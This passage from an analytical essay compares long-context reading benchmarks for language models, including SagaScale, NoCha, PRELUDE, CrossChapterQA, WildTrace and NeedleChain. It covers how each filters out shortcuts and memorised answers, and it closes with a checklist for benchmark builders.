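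The published repairs have the same difficulty. Each one closes some shortcuts and leaves others open.

### Discarding what models already know

The most direct repair is to write far too many questions and discard those that models can answer without the source. *SagaScale* did this for 103 novels, 77 in English and 26 in Chinese:

1. Software split each novel's page on Wikipedia, or on the Chinese encyclopaedia Baidu Baike, into segments. A language model kept the segments that summarize the story objectively.
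2. A model broke each segment into short statements, and software used each statement to retrieve three passages from the novel.
3. DeepSeek-R1 received the segment and the passages, and wrote questions with short answers.
4. A version of GPT-4o with web search looked up each answer. Questions survived only if it could confirm the answer.
5. Software dropped questions whose keywords returned very few Google results compared with other questions about the same novel. This was meant to remove questions that nobody would ask.
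6. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each tried to answer without the book. If any of them succeeded, the makers discarded the question.

This left 1,124 of 11,584 candidates, just under 10%. The last filter removed most of the others.

When *SagaScale* later tested models without the books, the best score was 11.7%. The score is low partly because of the filter, since four of the tested models had already failed every remaining question once. Those four still scored above zero on the second attempt (10.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro), so one failure doesn't prove that a model has no memory of the answer. If a model recalls an answer on half of its attempts, the question has a 50% chance of passing the filter with one attempt and a 12.5% chance with three.

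The 11.7% is better evidence because it comes from OpenAI's o1, which wasn't used in the filtering. It suggests that when four strong models can't answer a question from memory, other models of the same period mostly can't either. Models trained since then may be able to answer more of the questions from memory.

The filter also shifts the benchmark away from a novel's main events, which encyclopaedia summaries cover and models tend to get right. The remaining questions are about facts that a web search can confirm but all four models missed. The filter tends to remove guessable questions too. If a blind guess has a one-in-four chance of being right, a question has only a 32% chance of surviving four models with no information about the book. "Who left Clara at the ferry house?" could easily be removed this way, since a prominent older man is a natural guess.

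But questions with wrong reference answers tend to survive, because no model will recall an answer that isn't true. The makers checked 100 of the final questions by hand and found that 5 were not fully correct, which suggests about 56 in the whole set. If every wrong candidate got through, an error rate of just half a percent among the candidates would be enough to produce 56. The web check must have caught some errors, but it can also make mistakes.

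Filtering out remembered facts doesn't make the evidence for the remaining facts more spread out. One of the paper's sample questions asks what allows Toad to escape after he confesses to an engine driver, and the answer is that the train passes through a tunnel. (The paper attributes this to *Oliver Twist*, but it happens in *The Wind in the Willows*.) The confession and the tunnel are in the same scene. DeepSeek-R1 was instructed to write questions that combine pieces of evidence, but the evidence could come from different parts of one passage.

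The scores suggest that many of the questions are local. These four models can take in a million tokens, so they could attempt every question with the full book:

| | No book | Three passages | Repeated searches | Full book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.4 | 50.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 5.2 | 47.1 | 53.6 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.4 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.8 | 48.8 | 50.1 | 49.6 |

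Three passages, about 1,500 tokens in total, were enough to answer about half of the questions. With the full book, the three stronger models scored another 20 to 30 points higher. Some of the additional questions they answered must need more of the book, and others have local evidence that the search missed.

The advantage of the full text is probably larger than SagaScale's averages suggest. On novels that fit its context window, o1 answered 51.7% of questions correctly with the full text and 64.4% with repeated searches. But 31.1% of its full-text answers weren't in the required format, so the scoring software couldn't read them. Of the answers it could read, about 75% were correct.

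### Testing whether people can skim

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2022) used human readers to identify questions that were hard to answer by skimming. It is a multiple-choice test on articles and stories of about 5,000 tokens, with questions written by people who had read the whole text. Other people then answered the questions, some with unlimited time and some with only 45 seconds to skim the text or search it for a word. The hurried readers could answer only about half of the questions. The researchers marked a question as hard if most hurried readers got it wrong and most unhurried readers got it right.

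The test with unhurried readers is important because it catches questions with wrong reference answers. People who skim also miss these questions, so the skimming test alone would keep them, but careful readers don't agree with the reference answer. SagaScale's memory filter has no such check.

A time limit will also catch some local evidence that the question writer overlooked. If Clara retells her story in chapter 38, someone who searches for "ferry house" may find the retelling within 45 seconds, and the question about who left her there would then fail the test.

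A question can be hard to answer by skimming even if all its evidence is in one place. In the *Ghostbusters II* script, a few lines establish Oscar's relation to Dana, but a search for "son" or "mother" is unlikely to find them. The test therefore measures how hard the evidence is to find, which depends only partly on how far apart the pieces of evidence are.

The procedure also becomes expensive for novels, because every reader without a time limit has to finish the book. A person with 45 seconds does not represent well a model that can search a whole novel in that time. For current models, a tighter limit on text is a better equivalent than a limit on time, as in SagaScale's three-passage run.

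### Paired claims about recent books

For NoCha, Karpinska and colleagues recruited 23 people, mostly through the freelancing site Upwork, who had already read novels published in 2023 or 2024, so annotators didn't have to read the books for the project. They used new books to try to ensure that models hadn't learned the plots in training.

For NoCha, each reader wrote a true claim about a book and a false one about the same event or character, differing only in the false detail. In about 30% of the pairs, a model had written one of the two claims. In one pair, about the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*, the true claim is that Nusis, despite her professional skills, cannot work out what type of portal a key opens. The false claim is that she uses her skills to work it out. The reader explained that the "key" is really a cure for a poison, so it opens no portal.

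The model gets the whole book and one claim at a time, and receives credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly. A model that calls every claim true scores zero, and one that guesses independently on each claim scores 25%. GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 study, scored 55.8%. The correction for guessing on four-option questions applies here too, and it implies that GPT-4o labeled about 41% of pairs correctly without guessing. A model that did this and guessed on the rest would label about 71% of single claims correctly, so pair scoring removes a lot of credit for lucky guesses.

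Claude 3 Opus came second with 49.4%, and Gemini Pro 1.5 scored 48.1%. Every open-weight model scored below 25%, which suggests that they often gave the same label to both claims. Some of these models had been excellent at finding planted sentences. Command R, for example, found 98% of them in texts of 128,000 tokens but labeled at most 22.5% of NoCha's pairs correctly. Karpinska and colleagues found that models did much worse on fantasy and science fiction with a lot of invented background, so the mix of genres affects the score.

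Writing and checking the 1,001 pairs cost $3,330. Writers produced 6 to 10 pairs an hour because they had already read the books for their own enjoyment, and they weren't paid for that reading time. Running the commercial models cost about $8,000.

The 55.8% figure is now out of date. The team keeps the full set private so that the benchmark stays useful. According to NoCha's *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, the team added 164 pairs from 13 more books in November 2024 and has promised to keep adding books and models. Current scores on the private pairs are on the team's leaderboard.

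Outsiders can test only the public part, which covers four classic novels. Wizwand's *Long narrative understanding QA*, which collects published results, lists 65.1% for the retrieval system MiA-RAG. That equals 41 of the 63 public pairs, so it probably isn't a score on the private set. People would probably get about 95% of pairs right, judging by how rarely new readers disagreed with the labels, although Yu and colleagues call the public part "largely conquered". More importantly, GPT-4o did well on the public claims without the books, so a high score on this part is now weak evidence that a model can read a long text.

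Using recent books doesn't ensure that questions require long-range reasoning. In the sample that Karpinska and colleagues traced, just over half of the pairs needed a passage or less. A benchmark builder who wants to test long-range reasoning should label every pair by whether it needs more than a passage and report results for the two groups separately.

### New backstories for old books

PRELUDE uses new questions about existing books. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 write its 795 backstories, with instructions to keep them consistent with the novels.

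The annotators first looked for a specific detail that the novel contradicts, and found one in 94 backstories. In one of these, Eustace Scrubb, from the Narnia books, was born in London, but in the novel he was born in Cambridge. Another 267 backstories conflict with the plot, a character's motives or the style of the book. For example, a hermit teaches the general Xiahou Yuan magic that lets him march at great speed, but *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* is mostly realistic, and none of its generals uses magic. No single sentence in the novel contradicts this backstory. The remaining 434 backstories are consistent with their novels. The paper reports that 88% of items need evidence from several places, and this figure seems to include all 434.

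This procedure leaves few clues in the wording, because the same two models wrote all the backstories and tried to make each one fit. NarrativeXL, by contrast, used a model to invent false scenes, and BERT learned to recognize them without the book. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on about 700 of PRELUDE's items and tested it on the other 100. Without the books, its accuracy fell from 55.7% to 53.3%. They see this as a sign that the model lacks the necessary reasoning ability. It is also good evidence that the labels don't follow an obvious pattern, although 700 examples may be too few to learn a subtle one.

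Judging a backstory takes interpretation, so annotators sometimes disagree. One backstory implies that a monk in *Demi-Gods and Semi-Devils* is about 120 years old when he appears. Other characters are over 100 and still fight well, so whether 120 is plausible is a matter of opinion. The annotators reached a kappa of 0.78, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If this refers to the two main labels, they agreed on about 89% of items. A model may not be wrong when its answer differs from the reference on an item the annotators disagreed about.

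To reduce such disagreements, Yu and colleagues added three rules. Annotators had to ignore adaptations and real history, assume that nothing happened between the backstory and the start of the novel, and believe what characters say unless the book later exposes it as a lie. Anyone writing similar questions will need rules like these, and should give them to the models too.

Gemini 2.5 Pro got the best result on the full set, an F1 of 65.1 averaged over the two labels, without being given the book. It scored 60.7 when given passages from the book. Three people who knew the books scored 81.7 on the 100 test items.

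The gap between models and people isn't a fair measure of how well models read, because none of these runs gave a model a complete novel. The passages came to about 20,000 tokens, while the novels average 408,000. The people had read the whole book several times. A model with a million-token window could take in most of these novels, and testing one this way would make the comparison with people much more informative.

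The newest models in the study date from mid-2025. Since then, Wizwand has listed an accuracy of 62.96% for a system called HGMEM. No whole number of correct answers out of 795 gives that percentage, so it is probably a score on part of the benchmark or an average of several runs. Either way, it isn't evidence of how late-2026 models would do.

### Requiring passages that lie far apart

The repairs so far don't control how far apart the passages needed to answer a question are. A benchmark builder can control this by choosing two or more passages first and then writing a question that needs all of them.

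Trivedi and colleagues did this with short texts in *MuSiQue* (2022). They built about 25,000 questions by joining two to four simpler ones, so that each step after the first needs the answer to an earlier one. For example, a question about who wrote a certain novel and another about where that writer was born become a single question about where the novel's author was born. They kept a combination like this only if a model failed the second step when the writer's name was hidden. This removes questions like the ones Min and colleagues found in HotpotQA, which could be answered from part of the question. A model that handled only one step scored about 30 F1 points lower on MuSiQue than on earlier datasets.

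The evidence for a MuSiQue question lies in separate Wikipedia paragraphs, so MuSiQue doesn't test distance within a long text. But its central condition also applies to novels. In the ferry-house novel, a reader who has forgotten chapter 2 won't see why the judge's missing fingers matter, so the two passages are connected in the way MuSiQue requires.

*Reading Between the Chapters* introduced **CrossChapterQA** in November 2026, applying the idea of required passages to whole books. Claude Opus 5.5 read 14 English classics chapter by chapter and wrote 1,853 questions. For each question, it listed the two to six sections needed to answer it and gave evidence from each section, mostly quotations. In 79% of the questions, the first and last required sections are more than a quarter of the book apart.

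One question about *Black Beauty* asks which cough is heard three times and what it comes to mean. The answer depends on chapters 16, 24 and 40, where the mare Ginger coughs during a stable fire, after hard hunting and as a worn-out cab horse. A retrieval system found none of these chapters and answered with a different character's cough.

Having the model list the sections lets researchers measure search and reasoning separately, at a scale people could hardly match. The weakness is that the checks were incomplete. Software confirmed that the listed sections were far apart and that no question named a chapter, but not that a reader needs every listed section. People reviewed the wording of only the 254 *Black Beauty* questions.

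Some of the questions seem answerable without all of their required sections. The system built alongside the benchmark searched both passages and summaries. A judging model compared 1,119 of the system's answers with the references and found only 17.1% completely different. For the other answers, the system had retrieved fewer than half of the required sections on average. The judging was lenient, since partial answers and refusals didn't count as different. The system also had summaries and notes on the whole book, and the underlying model had almost certainly been trained on these classics.

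Answers based only on summaries and notes were flagged least often. The system chose which questions to handle this way, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that distance alone defeats a summary. Questions about how a character develops or why the book is arranged as it is had flag rates of 10% to 11%, compared with 23% for questions that link an early detail with a later scene. Benchmark builders who want to defeat summaries should probably favour small details over broad themes.

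**WildTrace** checks necessity much more thoroughly. For this benchmark, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WildTrace*, collected 214 incident reports and lesser-known literary works, some of them close to a million tokens long. Their procedure was:

1. Software and language models extracted events, people, dates and quotations from each text, and linked them wherever the text supports a connection.
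2. The team searched these links for sets of passages that together support a conclusion, such as several causes of one accident.
3. Only then did they write a question, a reference answer and a list of points to score.
4. They tested models without the document, which eliminated 38% of the candidates.
5. They tested each passage alone and removed each passage in turn, and rejected questions for which only part of the evidence was enough.
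6. They confirmed that strong readers could answer with all the passages in hand, and people reviewed the results.

Of 3,506 candidate questions, 481 (13.7%) remained. With the full documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.3%, the highest of 18 models, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.0%. Models did best at finding something that meets several scattered conditions (70% on average) and worst at inferring what would have happened if one event had gone differently (49%).

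The scoring gives partial credit, so these percentages aren't shares of questions answered correctly. One question, about a work of about 950,000 tokens, asks for a comparison of two episodes in which missing letters make an innocent person look guilty. The evidence for the first episode is about 9% of the way through the work, and the evidence for the second is about 80% of the way through. GPT-5.1 recovered parts of the first episode but not the full second one, and still received 45.7% for the question.

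The example also shows that a question's evidence can be far apart in the text without being connected in MuSiQue's sense. A reader can understand either episode without the other, and learns from the question what they have in common. Someone could therefore answer from two local summaries written by different people. Comparing the episodes still takes some reasoning, but it is easier than noticing that they belong together. Questions about causes or chains of events are less vulnerable to this shortcut.

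Removing marked passages one at a time can also miss evidence that nobody marked. Suppose the marked evidence for Clara's question is chapters 2 and 30. The answer doesn't follow from either chapter without the other, so both look necessary. But the question is still local if the retelling in chapter 38, which nobody noticed, answers it alone. A builder can check for this by giving a model the whole book except the marked passages. If the model still gets the answer, but fails without the book, the unmarked text must contain evidence.

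Chen and colleagues tested models only with full documents and left retrieval for later work. Testing models with retrieval, and separately with only a summary, would help show whether they can answer the questions from the proxies they are likely to have.

### Texts with no filler

No excerpt can replace a text if every sentence is needed to answer the question. In *NeedleChain*, Moon and Lim (2026) generated such texts from statements about wages. One person earned a stated amount last week, and everyone else earned twice as much, half as much or the same as someone already in the chain. The question is what the last person earned, which cannot be worked out if any sentence is missing.

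They put the same statements in three orders. In the forward version, the model can calculate each wage as it reads. In the backward version, the starting amount comes last. In the mixed version, the order is random. A fourth test used the same names but gave each person's wage directly, so that the model had to find only one sentence. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, in percent:

| Sentences | Find one sentence | Forward | Mixed | Backward |
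|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 91.5 |
| 20 | 99.5 | 94.0 | 86.0 | 65.0 |
| 50 | 99.5 | 80.5 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| 200 | 99.5 | 47.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Even in a text of only 200 sentences, or about 2,000 tokens, a model can be nearly perfect at finding one sentence but almost always fail to combine all of them.

But arithmetic explains part of the decline. With 50 sentences, most errors were miscalculations, while omitted sentences became a major cause as the texts grew. Moon and Lim let GPT-4o write code to do the sums, but this mostly didn't help, which suggests that it also had trouble tracking the chain. They tested few models that reason at length, partly because one, QwQ, took over 30 minutes on a single question with 100 sentences.

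More recent models also struggle when the answer depends on much of the text. On the artificial half of *Oolong* (2025), where models must combine information from across a text, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 90.9 with 8,000 tokens to 62.4 with 128,000, and GPT-5's fell from 85.6 to 46.4. Models from late 2026 may do better.

NeedleChain's text has no filler, so in the notation used for evidence distance, *S* = *L* and *H* = *L*. Scope is 1, and dispersion becomes 0 / 0 because no unneeded text lies between the passages. NeedleChain therefore tests how much evidence a model can combine, and the distances in it are tiny compared with those in a novel. It also doesn't rule out every short substitute for the full text. In the forward version, a model can keep a note of the latest name and wage and discard the rest.

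### What each repair gives up

| | Size | Evidence that the answers are right | Protection from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SagaScale | 1,124 questions | 95 of 100 sampled questions fully correct | Weakens with newer models, but the makers can filter again |
| NoCha | 1,001 pairs, with 164 added later | New readers agreed with 148 of 152 labels | Weakens as models learn the books |
| PRELUDE | 795 items | Kappa of 0.78 | New backstories, but some very famous books |
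| CrossChapterQA | 1,853 questions | A judging model gave the chosen answers 97.2 out of 100 on average | Very little, since the books are classics |
| WildTrace | 481 questions | Model checks, then human review | Filtered and lesser known, but public |
| NeedleChain | Unlimited | Software calculates the answers | Lasts, because software can change the names and amounts |

NeedleChain has the best reference answers and the most durable protection, but its questions, such as what the two-hundredth person in a chain of wages earned, have no practical use. A good score on it may not carry over to novels or incident reports. NoCha and WildTrace are closer to real reading, but they take human work to build, and models may eventually learn their questions.

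Questions that require interpretation also tend to produce more disagreement. New readers matched 97.4% of NoCha's labels but only 82% of PRELUDE's. PRELUDE's questions may well demand more thought about the book, but a model that scores 85% on them could be better than the annotators or just different from them. Benchmark builders may have to give up some of the most interesting questions to keep agreement high.

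Strict filters make large tests harder to build. The audit of story benchmarks showed that a test may need around 560 questions to reliably detect a 6-point difference between two runs. If candidate questions passed the filters at WildTrace's rate, it would take about 4,100 of them to get 560, and at SagaScale's rate about 5,800. Labelling 560 backstories at PRELUDE's pace would take 93 hours. Hiring people who have already read the books looks like good value, since 560 pairs would cost less than $1,900 at NoCha's average.

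Using new books protects a benchmark only for a while, because reviews and fan discussions appear soon after publication. NoCha's oldest recent novels are now about three years old. Keeping the questions private helps, but it doesn't stop a model from learning the plot. It also prevents outsiders from tracing the evidence or finding mistakes, which Yu and colleagues could do only for the public part. Publishing some questions and withholding others from the same books is a reasonable compromise, because a model that does much better on the published ones has probably seen them.

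### A checklist for builders

1. Write down the claim that the score should support. If it concerns distant evidence, set a minimum distance, such as a quarter of the source.
2. Choose texts that models don't know, and test this before writing any questions. Remove prefaces, blurbs and summaries from the files.
3. Recruit people who have already read the texts, and make them work with the text open.
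4. Find the passages first. Then write a question for which one passage is useless without the other, and make sure that the wording doesn't state the connection.
5. Use the same process to produce the right and wrong options.
6. Run every question without the document, on several strong models and at least three times each. Allow for guessing before discarding anything.
7. Run it with each required passage alone, with each one removed, and with the whole source except the required passages.
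8. Run it with a summary by someone who hasn't seen the questions.
9. Have a careful reader answer the surviving questions without seeing the reference answers. This catches the broken questions that the filters let through.
10. Keep the rejected questions that have correct answers, and label each with the shortcut that solved it. They make it possible to report a model's accuracy on both kinds of question.
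11. Repeat the no-document run for every new model, and replace a book once models can answer questions about it from memory.
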